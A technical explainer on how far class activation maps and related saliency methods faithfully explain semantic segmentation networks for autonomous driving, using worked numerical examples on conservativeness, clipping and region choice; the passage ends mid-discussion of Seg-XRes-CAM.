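# How reliable are saliency maps for explaining segmentation networks in autonomous driving?

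## What a segmentation network computes and what a saliency map claims about it

A semantic segmentation network is a neural network that assigns a class to every pixel of an image. In an automated car, it turns each camera frame into a map of road, pedestrians, vegetation and so on, which the software uses to plan the vehicle's path. A saliency map is a heatmap that scores how important each image location is to one of the network's predictions. Engineers use saliency maps to find out which parts of a scene led to a label. Most saliency methods come from work on classifiers, which give a single label to a whole image, and researchers disagree about how much the maps reveal even for classifiers.

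A labelling error shows why an engineer might want a saliency map. Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, trained several networks of one design on street scenes from a near-infrared camera that records 25 wavelength bands. The networks sort pixels into road, road marks, vegetation, sky and a remainder class, Other, which includes pavements (sidewalks). In one scene, the network that received a single band labelled the pavement as vegetation, and the network that received three bands did little better. The error could have several causes. Pavement and leaves may reflect the same amount of light in the bands the network received, in which case a better sensor would help. The training images may contain too few pavements of this kind. Or the network may have come to rely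 on a neighbouring hedge, so that it tends to label whatever lies beside a hedge as vegetation. Each cause has a different remedy, and an engineer can't tell from the wrong label alone which cause is responsible.

### From pixels to activations

A segmentation network computes its labels in a sequence of layers. Each layer turns a stack of two-dimensional maps of numbers into a new stack. The first layer's input is the image itself, with one map per colour band. In a convolutional layer, each new number is a weighted sum of the numbers in a small window of the previous maps, usually 3×3 positions wide. The weights are learned, and the same weights apply at every position in the image. After most convolutions, a rectified linear unit (ReLU) replaces negative results with zero. The resulting values are called activations, and each two-dimensional map of activations within a layer is a channel.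 For example, one channel may be strongly active along edges and another on leafy texture.

Training sets the network's weights by comparing its output with hand-labelled images and nudging each weight in the direction that reduces the error. That direction comes from a gradient, the rate at which one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Many saliency methods reuse this calculation but hold the weights fixed and compute how fast the score of a class changes with a pixel or an activation.

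The networks in the pavement example are U-Nets. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) introduced the design for microscope images. An earlier approach ran a network separately on a patch around every pixel, which was slow. Larger patches gave the network more context but required more downsampling, which made it less precise about where things were. A U-Net has two halves and processes the whole image at once.

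Its first half, the encoder, shrinks the image in stages. Each stage applies two 3×3 convolutions and then a pooling step, which halves the height and width by keeping only the largest value in each 2×2 block. The number of channels doubles at each stage. At the narrowest layer, the bottleneck, a single position summarises a large part of the scene. The decoder then restores the size in matching stages. Each stage enlarges the maps, halves the number of channels, and appends a copy of the encoder's maps from the corresponding level. Later literature calls the links that carry these copies skip connections, which *Medical Image Segmentation Review* (2022) defines as connections that skip over at least one layer. According to the survey *Is the medical image segmentation problem solved?* (2025), they help the decoder to locate objects. They do this by supplying the positional detail that pooling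 discards.

In this layout, evidence about a pixel reaches the output by several routes. The route through the bottleneck carries context from a wide area around the pixel. The shortest skip connection carries fine detail, such as edges, almost directly from the start of the network to its end. A heatmap computed from the bottleneck alone leaves out what the skip connections carry.

### The last step in full

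The final layer of a U-Net is a 1×1 convolution, one whose window covers a single position. Neighbouring pixels therefore play no part in this step. For the pixel in row $r$ and column $s$, the layer computes one raw score, or logit, for each class $c$:

$$y^c_{rs} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w^c_k \, A_k(r,s) + b^c$$

$A_k(r,s)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at that pixel, $w^c_k$ is the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$, and $b^c$ is a constant for the class, its bias. The original U-Net has $K=64$ channels at this point. The driving networks have 32 channels and five classes, which makes 160 weights and, in a standard layer of this type, five biases. (The text of the driving paper gives each class 32 biases, which looks like a slip.) A function known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

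$$p^c_{rs} = \frac{\exp(y^c_{rs})}{\sum_{c'} \exp(y^{c'}_{rs})}$$

The class with the highest logit also has the highest probability, and it becomes the pixel's label.

For example, suppose a network has only three channels and two classes, and its activations at a pavement pixel are 3, 1 and 2.

| | Activation | Weight, vegetation | Product | Weight, Other | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
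| Channel 2 | 1 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Channel 3 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Bias | | | 0.1 | | 0.0 |
| Logit | | | **1.6** | | **1.4** |

Vegetation has the higher probability, at about 55%. The table also shows the reason for the error. Channel 1 favours vegetation by 0.9 and channel 2 favours Other by 0.8, so they nearly cancel, and the bias adds slightly to vegetation's lead. Channel 3 raises both logits equally, so it contributes to the vegetation score but does not affect the choice between the classes. Explaining what raised the vegetation logit is therefore different from explaining why the network chose vegetation over Other, and most saliency methods address the first.

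This calculation is exact. A score that is a weighted sum can be read off term by term, which is why *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, a study of how people walk, describes every decision of a linear model as transparent. Tracing the score back to places in the image is harder because a method also has to account for the earlier layers. Channel 1's strong activation at the pavement pixel came from a window of earlier activations, each of which came from a window before that, with ReLU and pooling steps in between.

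### The families of saliency method

The oldest approach that still matters for segmentation uses the gradient of the score with respect to the input pixels. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts from a linear model, where the size of a weight measures the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given image, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score. The map shows their magnitudes, taking the largest across the colour channels at each pixel. A bright pixel is one where a small change would alter the score a lot, which need not match what would happen if the object were absent. The method takes a single backward pass, and Simonyan and colleagues built it for a classifier with 1,000 classes.

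Layer-wise relevance propagation instead divides up the output score itself. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) distribute the score backwards through the network so that the total stays the same at every layer. In the simplest version of the rule, each unit's share is proportional to its activation times its weight. Positive values at the pixels then count as evidence for the class, and negative values as evidence against it. Bach and colleagues warn that preserving the total does not guarantee a meaningful result. They construct a rule that preserves it but gives every input the same sign as the score, as if no part of an image could count against the prediction. This method was also first developed for classifiers. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection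 through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) extended it to segmentation by starting the backward pass from a chosen set of output pixels, called the region of interest, such as a whole bus or only its wheels.

Class activation maps (CAMs) trace a prediction back to an internal layer rather than to the pixels. A CAM is a sum of that layer's channels, weighted for the class and enlarged to the size of the image. In Grad-CAM, the best-known variant, each channel's weight is its gradient averaged over all locations. Both the original CAM and Grad-CAM explain classifiers. *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping* (2020) adapted Grad-CAM to segmentation as Seg-Grad-CAM and described the interpretation of segmentation as still largely unexplored.

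The remaining family of methods changes the image and records what happens to the output. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) covered parts of an image to find out which ones mattered to a classifier. Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to segmentation in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, searching for the smallest part of the image that must stay visible for the network to keep its prediction inside a region of interest. Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024) also look for a minimally sufficient region in *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation*, and note that most saliency research still concerns classification. Masking gives direct evidence of cause and effect, but it requires running the network many times on images with pieces missing.

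### Faithful and plausible explanations

These methods can produce quite different maps for the same prediction, so an engineer needs a reason to prefer one. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) explain why it is a mistake to choose a map because it looks right in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion piece about language models whose argument also applies to images. They call an explanation plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model arrived at its prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their account, a heatmap is a claim that some parts of the input mattered more to the model than others, and one can test this claim, for example by erasing those parts. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, states the full requirement for images, which is that a map should identify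 all regions that substantially influence the output and no others.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, since anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also object to scoring explanations against human-supplied correct answers, because an explanation must also work for wrong predictions. For example, the mislabelled pavement lies outside the true outline of the vegetation, so a map that correctly traced the error to the pavement's surface would score badly against that outline.

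Most research on segmentation has not followed this advice. *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (Sakib, Aranya and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers almost always judge saliency maps for segmentation by how plausible they look. For example, *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) overlays its heatmaps on hand-labelled object masks and treats the close match as strong support for its numerical results.

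With a classifier, a match of this kind does carry some information. Simonyan and colleagues trained a network on image labels, without outlines or boxes. They used its saliency maps as the starting point for separating objects from the background, and entered the result in an object localization competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, whose system was trained on location data. The maps therefore located objects to a fair degree, even though the network was trained without object locations.

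A segmentation network has had the outlines throughout its training, and its output is already a set of two-dimensional maps, one per class. Anyone who colours the vegetation logits from blue to red gets a convincing heatmap in the shape of the hedge. As an explanation it would be empty, because it only repeats the label. The last-layer formula makes the point exact. Take the channels that enter the final layer, use that layer's own weights for vegetation as coefficients, and add up. The resulting class activation map is

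$$\sum_k w^c_k A_k(r,s) = y^c_{rs} - b^c,$$

which is the logit map minus a constant. It will resemble the object whenever the network segments the object well, whatever evidence in the image the network relied on. The sum is perfectly correct as an account of the last step, and it leaves the engineer's question about the pavement where it was.

Other work confirms how similar segmentation masks and heatmaps are. *Model Guidance via Explanations Turns Image Classifiers into Segmentation Models* (Yu, Franzen and colleagues, 2024) shows formal parallels between the computation of certain heatmaps and an encoder-decoder network, and obtains competitive segmentations by training the heatmaps directly. *What You See is What You Classify* (2022) instead uses masks as explanations, training a second network to produce one mask per class to explain a classifier. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual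 Recognition* (2025) lists segmentation masks alongside heatmaps as a form of explanation.

A saliency map that departs from the object's outline may be more faithful than one that follows it. Hoyer and colleagues examined a street scene in which the motorbike was the context that supported the label "rider". In another scene, the network correctly labelled a cyclist's legs as rider but mistook the upper body for a pedestrian, and the bicycle was salient only for the legs. Scoring the maps by their overlap with the rider's outline would count the motorbike and the bicycle as errors, although a developer would most want to know about them.

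Critics of saliency maps can also claim too much. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that any explanation simplifies the model, so a critic who looks for an input on which it fails will nearly always find one. They propose measuring degrees of faithfulness for a particular model, task or type of input, instead of calling an explanation "faithful" or "unfaithful". On this view, a single counterexample does not discredit a method, and how faithful a map needs to be depends on its purpose.

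### What driving developers want from the maps

Saliency maps are most often used to find faults. *Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll et al., 2022), a survey by a consortium of car suppliers and research institutes, describes a strong interest in understanding how networks process information in order to identify and remove their weaknesses. An imperfect map can still be useful here. If it points to the hedge, the engineer can cover the hedge, run the network again and see whether the pavement is still labelled as vegetation. An unfaithful map wastes time, and does real harm mainly when it looks so sensible that nobody investigates further.

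Some developers also intend saliency maps for passengers. *OD-XAI* (2022) trained three networks to separate road from surroundings on 289 images from the KITTI driving data set, and drew Grad-CAM and gradient maps for the best of them. It presents the maps as an aid to engineers and a reason for passengers to trust the car. The case for passengers is much weaker, because they have no way to test a map and their trust depends only on how plausible it looks.

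Investigating a failure is even more demanding. *Visual Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving Using Semantic Segmentation* (Hofmarcher, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2019) lists legal and insurance matters among the reasons for wanting explanations, along with engineers' need for provable guarantees of quality. After a collision, investigators need to explain the network's output on one particular frame, and a method that is right about most frames may be wrong about that one.

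Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues had another purpose, which was to compare sensors. Segmentation networks are usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. If a network labels 100 pixels as vegetation, 100 pixels really are vegetation, and 80 are common to both, the combined area is 120 pixels and the IoU is 67%. For the class Other, which includes the pavements, the IoU rose from 70.29% with one band to 77.23% with three and 80.94% with all 25. The network with all the bands therefore did better on this class, but the IoU doesn't show how it used them. Using saliency maps to find out means comparing maps from different networks. A given value then has to mean the same thing in each map, because comparing the shapes of the bright areas is not enough. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple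 sclerosis lesion segmentation* (2024) finds that earlier saliency methods for segmentation don't meet this requirement, since their absolute values can't be compared even between images or objects. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues propose requiring the values of a map to add up to the logit they explain, which would make them comparable.

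## Do the values add up? Class activation maps for image classifiers

The idea that a map's values should add up to the score comes from research on classifiers. It is simpler to state there because each class has a single score for the whole image. Let $y^c$ be the logit of class $c$, and let $L^c_{ij}$ be the map's value at row $i$ and column $j$ of the layer that supplies the channels. The map is conservative if

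$$\sum_{i,j} L^c_{ij} = y^c.$$

*Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (Kim, Koo and colleagues, 2020) states this equation as the goal of CAM methods in general, and Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues call the property conservativeness. In a conservative map, a value of 3 means that a location added 3 to the logit, a value of −1 means that it took 1 away, and the values of all locations sum to the logit.

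### The original class activation map

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced the CAM for networks that end in two particular steps. Global average pooling reduces each channel of the last convolutional layer to one number, its average over all locations. A linear layer then computes each logit as a weighted sum of these averages. With $K$ channels and $Z$ locations,

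$$y^c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w^c_k \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_k(i,j) \right) + b^c .$$

The order of addition makes no difference, so one can sum over the channels first and the locations afterwards:

$$y^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \left( \sum_{k=1}^{K} w^c_k \, A_k(i,j) \right) + b^c .$$

The expression in brackets is the class activation map. Its values add up to $Z(y^c - b^c)$, the logit minus its bias, multiplied by the number of locations. In Zhou and colleagues' version, the values add up to the logit itself, because they sum the activations instead of averaging them and set the bias to zero. Setting the bias to zero had little or no effect on accuracy.

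The derivation works because pooling ignores position. An activation of 5 contributes the same amount wherever it occurs, so one weight per channel is enough. Many networks of the time did not end with this pooling step, so Zhou and colleagues had to remove the last layers of three standard designs and retrain them, which in most cases lowered accuracy by one or two percentage points. The resulting maps located objects fairly well. Their error on the ImageNet localization test was 42.9%, or 37.1% with hand-tuned rules for drawing the boxes, compared with 46.4% for the gradient maps of Simonyan and colleagues.

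### Grad-CAM and the averaged gradient

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, removed the need to rebuild the network by putting averaged gradients in place of the learned weights:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_k(i,j)}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k \, A_k(i,j) \right).$$

One can compute Grad-CAM for any network with convolutional layers, and *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) still describes it as a standard baseline. In a network that ends in global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient equals $w^c_k / Z$ at every location, so its average is also $w^c_k / Z$, and Grad-CAM reproduces the original CAM divided by $Z$. Before the ReLU, the Grad-CAM values add up to $y^c - b^c$.

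In other networks, the later layers may treat the same activation differently depending on its location. For example, if a channel has activations of 2 and 4 at its two locations, and the next layer multiplies them by 3 and −1, the score is $3 \times 2 - 1 \times 4 = 2$.

| | Location 1 | Location 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 4 | |
| Weight, which is also the gradient | 3 | −1 | |
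| Grad-CAM | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Element-wise weighting | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Element-wise weighting, negatives clipped | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM returns the activations unchanged, and they add up to 6 instead of 2. Worse, it marks location 2 as the strongest support for the class, although that location lowered the score by 4. Element-wise weighting, which multiplies each activation by its own gradient, gets the sum and the signs right.

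The size of the error has a simple form. Write $g_k(i,j)$ for the gradient at a location. Before clipping,

$$\sum_{i,j,k} \alpha^c_k A_k(i,j) = \sum_{i,j,k} g_k(i,j) A_k(i,j) - Z \sum_k \mathrm{cov}(g_k, A_k),$$

where the covariance runs over the locations of a channel. In the example it is −2, and with two locations Grad-CAM overshoots by 4. The sum survives if the gradient is the same everywhere, or if the errors of different channels happen to cancel. It fails when a channel tends to be most active exactly where the later layers count it least, or most.

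### HiResCAM and its condition

Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, make element-wise weighting the whole method:

$$L^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_k(i,j)} \, A_k(i,j).$$

Their proof covers networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last convolutional layer. Such a layer gives each activation at each location its own weight, so

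$$y^c = \sum_{i,j,k} w^c_k(i,j) \, A_k(i,j) + b^c .$$

The derivative of the score with respect to an activation is that activation's weight. The products in the HiResCAM formula are therefore the terms that the network added to get the score, grouped by location, and they sum to $y^c - b^c$. Grad-CAM multiplies each whole channel by one number, so it can only rescale the channel's pattern or reverse its sign.

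Draelos and Carin offer no guarantee for maps computed at earlier layers or for networks with several fully connected layers, and they know of no gradient method with a guarantee for every network. Users don't always observe these limits. *On Thin Ice* (2025), a study of wildlife in aerial photographs, chose HiResCAM and a similar method because they avoid averaging over locations, but applied them at a layer inside an object detector, with many more layers after it. Grad-CAM's flaw, however, disappears in some very common classifiers. ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet all end in global average pooling and one linear layer, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give the same map at the last convolutional layer, apart from a constant factor.

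Draelos and Carin had to build variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling step to see any difference between HiResCAM and Grad-CAM. They trained both variants on 7,087 photographs labelled with 20 classes from the PASCAL VOC collection and compared the maps on 1,449 others. They measured each map's distance from "the locations the model used", which they took to be the HiResCAM map itself, citing the proof as justification. HiResCAM's distance was therefore 0 for every class, while Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes in the ResNet variant. Grad-CAM's distances show that averaging has a noticeable effect in trained networks, not only in invented examples.

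Draelos and Carin showed crowd workers 250 pairs of maps without saying which method had made which. For each pair, five of the 42 workers answered each of three questions, for a total of 3,750 answers. Workers more often judged Grad-CAM's maps smoother or rounder in all 20 classes, and better focused on the object in 18. For sofas, they found Grad-CAM better focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM in 13%. Grad-CAM also overlapped slightly more with the hand-drawn outlines, with a mean IoU of 31.8% against 29.1% in the ResNet variant. By these criteria, Grad-CAM looks like the better explanation, even though its maps misrepresent the model's calculation. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Draelos and Carin reject a match with the object as a test of correctness.

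In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) ran a test whose correct answer does not depend on HiResCAM. They trained a VGG-type classifier with some weights fixed at zero, so that no information from the lowest 24% of the image could affect its output. Its top prediction was still correct for 66.5% of images, compared with 71.5% without the block. They then gave it pictures of two animals of the same kind, one of them in the blocked strip, and compared the strength of each map within the strip (the square root of its summed squares) with that of the whole map. On their composite photographs, this ratio averaged 22.7% for Grad-CAM and 0.0% for HiResCAM. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by its own gradient, which is zero for blocked activations, so it could not have highlighted them.

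However, HiResCAM had the opposite problem. Its enlarged map was blank over the lowest 61% of the image, although only 24% of the image was hidden from the network. Each activation in a late layer draws on a wide window of pixels, so activations above the block still carried information from lower parts of the image. Enlarging the activation grid to image size assigns each value only to the pixels at its own position and omits the rest of the window. The HiResCAM proof concerns activations and does not establish which pixels produced them.

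### Extended-CAM's derivation

Kim and colleagues arrived at the same element-wise formula by a different route, which does not limit the number of layers that follow. They write the logit as a function of all the activations in the last convolutional layer and expand it in a series:

$$y^c = C + \sum_{i,j,k} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_k(i,j)} A_k(i,j) + \text{terms of second and higher order}.$$

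They drop the higher-order terms, arguing that the usual activation functions are approximately piecewise linear. They also drop the constant $C$, which they report to be insignificant without giving figures. This leaves a sum over locations, where each location's contribution is its value in the map.

Dropping the higher-order terms causes no error in networks with ReLUs, because such a network is exactly linear as long as the same units stay active, and the gradient describes that linear piece. The error comes from dropping the constant, which differs from piece to piece. Suppose two activations $a$ and $b$ pass through one further unit, and the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 3)$. If both are 2, the score is 1 and both gradients are 1, so the map is (2, 2). It adds up to 4, which is too high by 3 because the constant −3 is missing. If both are 1, the score, the gradients and the constant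 are all zero, so the map is exactly right. No fixed correction works for both images. Extended-CAM is therefore conservative only to the extent that the biases in the later layers have little effect on the score.

Kim and colleagues also changed how they enlarge the map to the size of the image. In their VGG-16 classifier, a 14×14 grid covers 224×224 pixels, so each cell corresponds to a square 16 pixels wide. But the pixels that influence a cell form a roughly bell-shaped patch with a standard deviation of about 32 pixels. Kim and colleagues therefore spread each cell's value over a patch of that shape, which addresses the problem of HiResCAM's blank area more directly than ordinary enlargement does. However, their formula does not scale the patches to a fixed total, and cells near the edge lose the part of their patch that falls outside the image. The final heatmap therefore no longer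 adds up to the score, even where the grid did.

This work also suggests that people like Grad-CAM's maps because averaging the gradient implicitly smooths them. Kim and colleagues obtained results quite similar to Grad-CAM's by blurring the element-wise map with a standard deviation of 20 pixels. In their masking tests, the element-wise map did better than Grad-CAM only after it was smoothed.

### Clipping negative values

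Grad-CAM's formula ends in a ReLU because Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to show only what supports the class, and they expected negative values to belong mostly to other objects. The ReLU helps Grad-CAM locate objects, and removing it raised the localization error on ImageNet from 59.65% to 74.98%. It also simplifies the map for readers who want to see the evidence for a class.

A clipped map only partly explains the score. In the last row of the table, a score of 2 appears as 6 points of support and nothing against. In the pavement scene, clipping would hide any places that counted against vegetation, and an engineer would want to know whether the network detected that evidence or missed it.

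Selvaraju and colleagues suggest making a second map, for counter-evidence, by reversing the sign of the gradients. With element-wise weighting, the values then add up again, since the two maps would be (6, 0) and (0, 4), and 6 − 4 = 2. With Grad-CAM's own averaged gradient, they don't add up in this example, because the reversed average is −1, which makes both values negative, and the ReLU sets the whole second map to zero.

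Sources disagree about whether Extended-CAM should clip negative values. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues say that the 2023 journal version of the method recommends clipping, and they object that clipping breaks conservativeness. In the 2020 preprint, however, Kim and colleagues tried clipping with a ReLU in several places and got the best results without it. An easy compromise is to keep the signed values for any calculation and clip only the picture. Many published heatmaps are also rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which removes the link to the score even if nothing was clipped.

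### Is a correct sum enough?

In the two-location example, every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 is conservative, including (−4, 6), which gets both signs wrong, and (1, 1), which gives each location an equal share and explains nothing. Bach and colleagues gave the same warning about layer-wise relevance propagation.

This also happens in practice. XGrad-CAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that its inventors designed with conservation as one of two axioms. Up to a constant factor, it computes a channel's coefficient by weighting the gradient at each location by that location's share of the channel's total activation, then adding up the results. In the example, the coefficient is $\frac{2}{6} \times 3 + \frac{4}{6} \times (-1) = \frac{1}{3}$, and the map is $(\frac{2}{3}, \frac{4}{3})$. The sum is exactly 2, but the location that lowered the score is again the brightest. In the test with the invisible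 strip, Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured 23.8% for XGrad-CAM, slightly worse than Grad-CAM, so conservation did not stop it from highlighting pixels that the network could not see.

The answer (6, −4) is right because each value equals the effect of removing a location. Setting the first activation to zero lowers the score by 6, and setting the second to zero raises it by 4. After a linear layer, these effects always add up to the score without its bias, but after a ReLU they may not. With $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 3)$ and both activations at 2, removing either one takes the score from 1 to 0, so the two effects add up to 2. Both effects are correct, because the network needed both locations. Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, make the sum match the score by giving each location ½. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) credits methods of this kind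 with precise numerical contributions, in contrast to CAM's heatmaps. But an engineer can't tell from a value of ½ what would happen if that part of the scene disappeared.

Score-CAM, which was not designed for conservation, computes its coefficients without gradients. It enlarges each channel to the size of the image, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, multiplies the image by it, and runs the network on the result. Channels get larger coefficients when the masked image better preserves the class score. A softmax then makes the coefficients add up to one, so the map's total has no fixed relation to the logit. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues criticize Score-CAM for this because its procedure differs from the network's own calculation.

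The procedure does avoid a weakness of gradients, which *MetaCAM* (2023) gives as a reason for using such methods. A gradient can be zero where the evidence is strongest. If a score rises with an activation up to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at an activation of 2 is zero, and both Grad-CAM and HiResCAM leave the location blank even though the score depends on it entirely. Score-CAM can detect the dependence because it changes the input by a large amount. However, it needs one run of the network per channel, and it still applies a single coefficient to each channel. In the test with the invisible strip, it scored 19.9%, not much better than Grad-CAM, which suggests that using one coefficient for a whole channel causes this error, whether or not the coefficient comes from gradients.

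Fahim, Saqib and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Gradient Weight's Influence over Saliency Map Estimation*, keep the local information but no longer require the map's values to sum to the score. They clip the element-wise map and mask the channels with it before applying Grad-CAM's averaged coefficients. In the two-location example, the result is (12, 0), which sums to six times the score but highlights the correct location. For an engineer who only wants to know which part of the scene to cover up first, this is more useful than XGrad-CAM's map, which has the correct total.

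Conservativeness is most useful when the values themselves matter, such as when comparing networks. Even then, the logit is an awkward total for them to add up to. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) objects that the values of a CAM do not add up to the probability, and that adding a constant to the underlying scores can change the map without changing the prediction. Two networks could assign identical probabilities to every image even if one network's logits were always 5 higher. The totals of their conservative maps would then differ by 5, although neither network had found more evidence than the other.

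Subtracting one class's map from another's removes this ambiguity, because softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. If both maps are conservative and unclipped, the values of the resulting map add up to the difference between the two classes' scores. At the pavement pixel, vegetation scored 1.6 and Other scored 1.4, so subtracting Other's map from vegetation's would give values that add up to 0.2.

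## What changes when every pixel has its own score

A classifier with five classes produces five logits per image, while a segmentation network with the same classes produces five per pixel, or about 2.6 million for a 512×1024 frame. A gradient-based map explains one number at a time, so anyone adapting such a method to segmentation must first decide which logits to explain and how to combine them.

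Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers, who introduced Seg-Grad-CAM in *Towards Interpretable Semantic Segmentation via Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping*, simply add them up. The user picks a class $c$ and a region of interest $M$, and the sum of that class's logits over the region takes the place of the classifier's score in the Grad-CAM formula:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{u,v} \frac{\partial \sum_{(r,s) \in M} y^c_{rs}}{\partial A_k(u,v)}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha^c_k \, A_k(i,j) \right).$$

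The region $M$ can be one pixel, one object or the whole image, and the choice determines what the map explains. Suppose an engineer wants to know why the network labelled a patch of pavement as vegetation in an image that also contains a large hedge. If $M$ contains every pixel labelled vegetation, the hedge supplies most of the summed score, and the map mainly explains why the network recognized the hedge. To explain the error, the engineer has to restrict $M$ to the mislabelled patch.

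Vinogradova and colleagues trained a U-Net on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, and published two heatmaps computed at the network's bottleneck. The first explains a single pixel of the class Flat and mostly highlights similar pixels of that class. The second explains the class Sky over the whole image and is brightest on a tree, which they suggest may be highly informative for predicting sky. But because $M$ covered the whole image, the sum also included the sky logits of the tree's own pixels. The map would highlight anything that raised those logits, which could also explain the bright tree, and the heatmap doesn't show which explanation is right. Vinogradova and colleagues call their results promising and leave a quantitative test on synthetic images to future work.

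They also report that the maps increasingly resemble the logits and the final segmentation from the bottleneck towards the output. A small example shows why.

### Four pixels and two channels

In the table's example, the image has four pixels and the last layer has two channels, with weights of 2 and −1 for the class and no bias. The lower rows show the explanation for the logit of pixel 1, before any clipping.

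| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | |
| Channel 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | |
| Logit | 5 | 2 | −2 | 2 | |
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 1.25 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| Mean pooling over pixels 1 and 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| Max pooling over pixels 1 and 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Element-wise weighting | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The logit of pixel 1 depends only on the activations at pixel 1, so its gradients are 2 and −1 there and zero at the other three pixels. Seg-Grad-CAM averages the gradients over all four locations, which gives coefficients of 0.5 and −0.25, and applies these everywhere. Each pixel's value is then a quarter of its own logit. The values add up to 1.75 instead of 5, and pixels 2 and 4 appear to support the result, although changing them would not affect it.

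If the engineer asks about pixel 3 instead, the same two gradients appear at a different location. Their averages don't change, so neither does the map. After clipping, the explanation of pixel 3 is blank at pixel 3 itself, the only place that mattered. In general, for a region of $n$ pixels and a last layer with $Z$ locations, the unclipped map is

$$L^c_{ij} = \frac{n}{Z} \left( y^c_{ij} - b^c \right).$$

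At this layer, Seg-Grad-CAM produces the logit map whichever region is chosen. A larger region only makes the whole map brighter, and rescaling the values to run from 0 to 1 removes that difference.

Element-wise weighting correctly gives (5, 0, 0, 0), but the engineer learns very little from this because a 1×1 convolution uses only one position to compute each score, so no other position could have contributed. If the region is the whole image, both methods return the logits, (5, 2, −2, 2), which produce an uninformative heatmap in the shape of the hedge. To learn where in the scene the evidence came from, the engineer has to go back to an earlier layer.

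### Seg-XRes-CAM and Seg-HiRes-Grad-CAM

Seg-Grad-CAM has the same defect in a milder form at earlier layers. It applies a single coefficient per channel across the whole image, so the map can highlight places outside the explained pixel's receptive field, the part of the image that can influence it. Vinogradova and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting the heatmap to the relevant area.

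Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau (2023) make the same objection in *Seg-XRes-CAM*. The top left corner of an image is unlikely to have affected the labels of a region in the bottom right, yet Seg-Grad-CAM weights both corners alike. They adopt the element-wise weighting that Draelos and Carin introduced for classifiers, but first pool the gradients within windows whose size can be adjusted to make the weighting finer or coarser. They then enlarge the pooled gradients to their original size and multiply them by the activations. A window of one location gives pure element-wise weighting, and a window as large as the layer, with average pooling, gives Seg-Grad-CAM.

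The table shows the effect of a window that covers pixels 1 and 2. Mean pooling moves half of each gradient to pixel 2, and the sum drops to 3.5. In channel 2, where the gradients are −1 and 0, max pooling keeps the 0 and so removes the only evidence against the class. The map becomes (6, 2, 0, 0), which is too high at both pixels.

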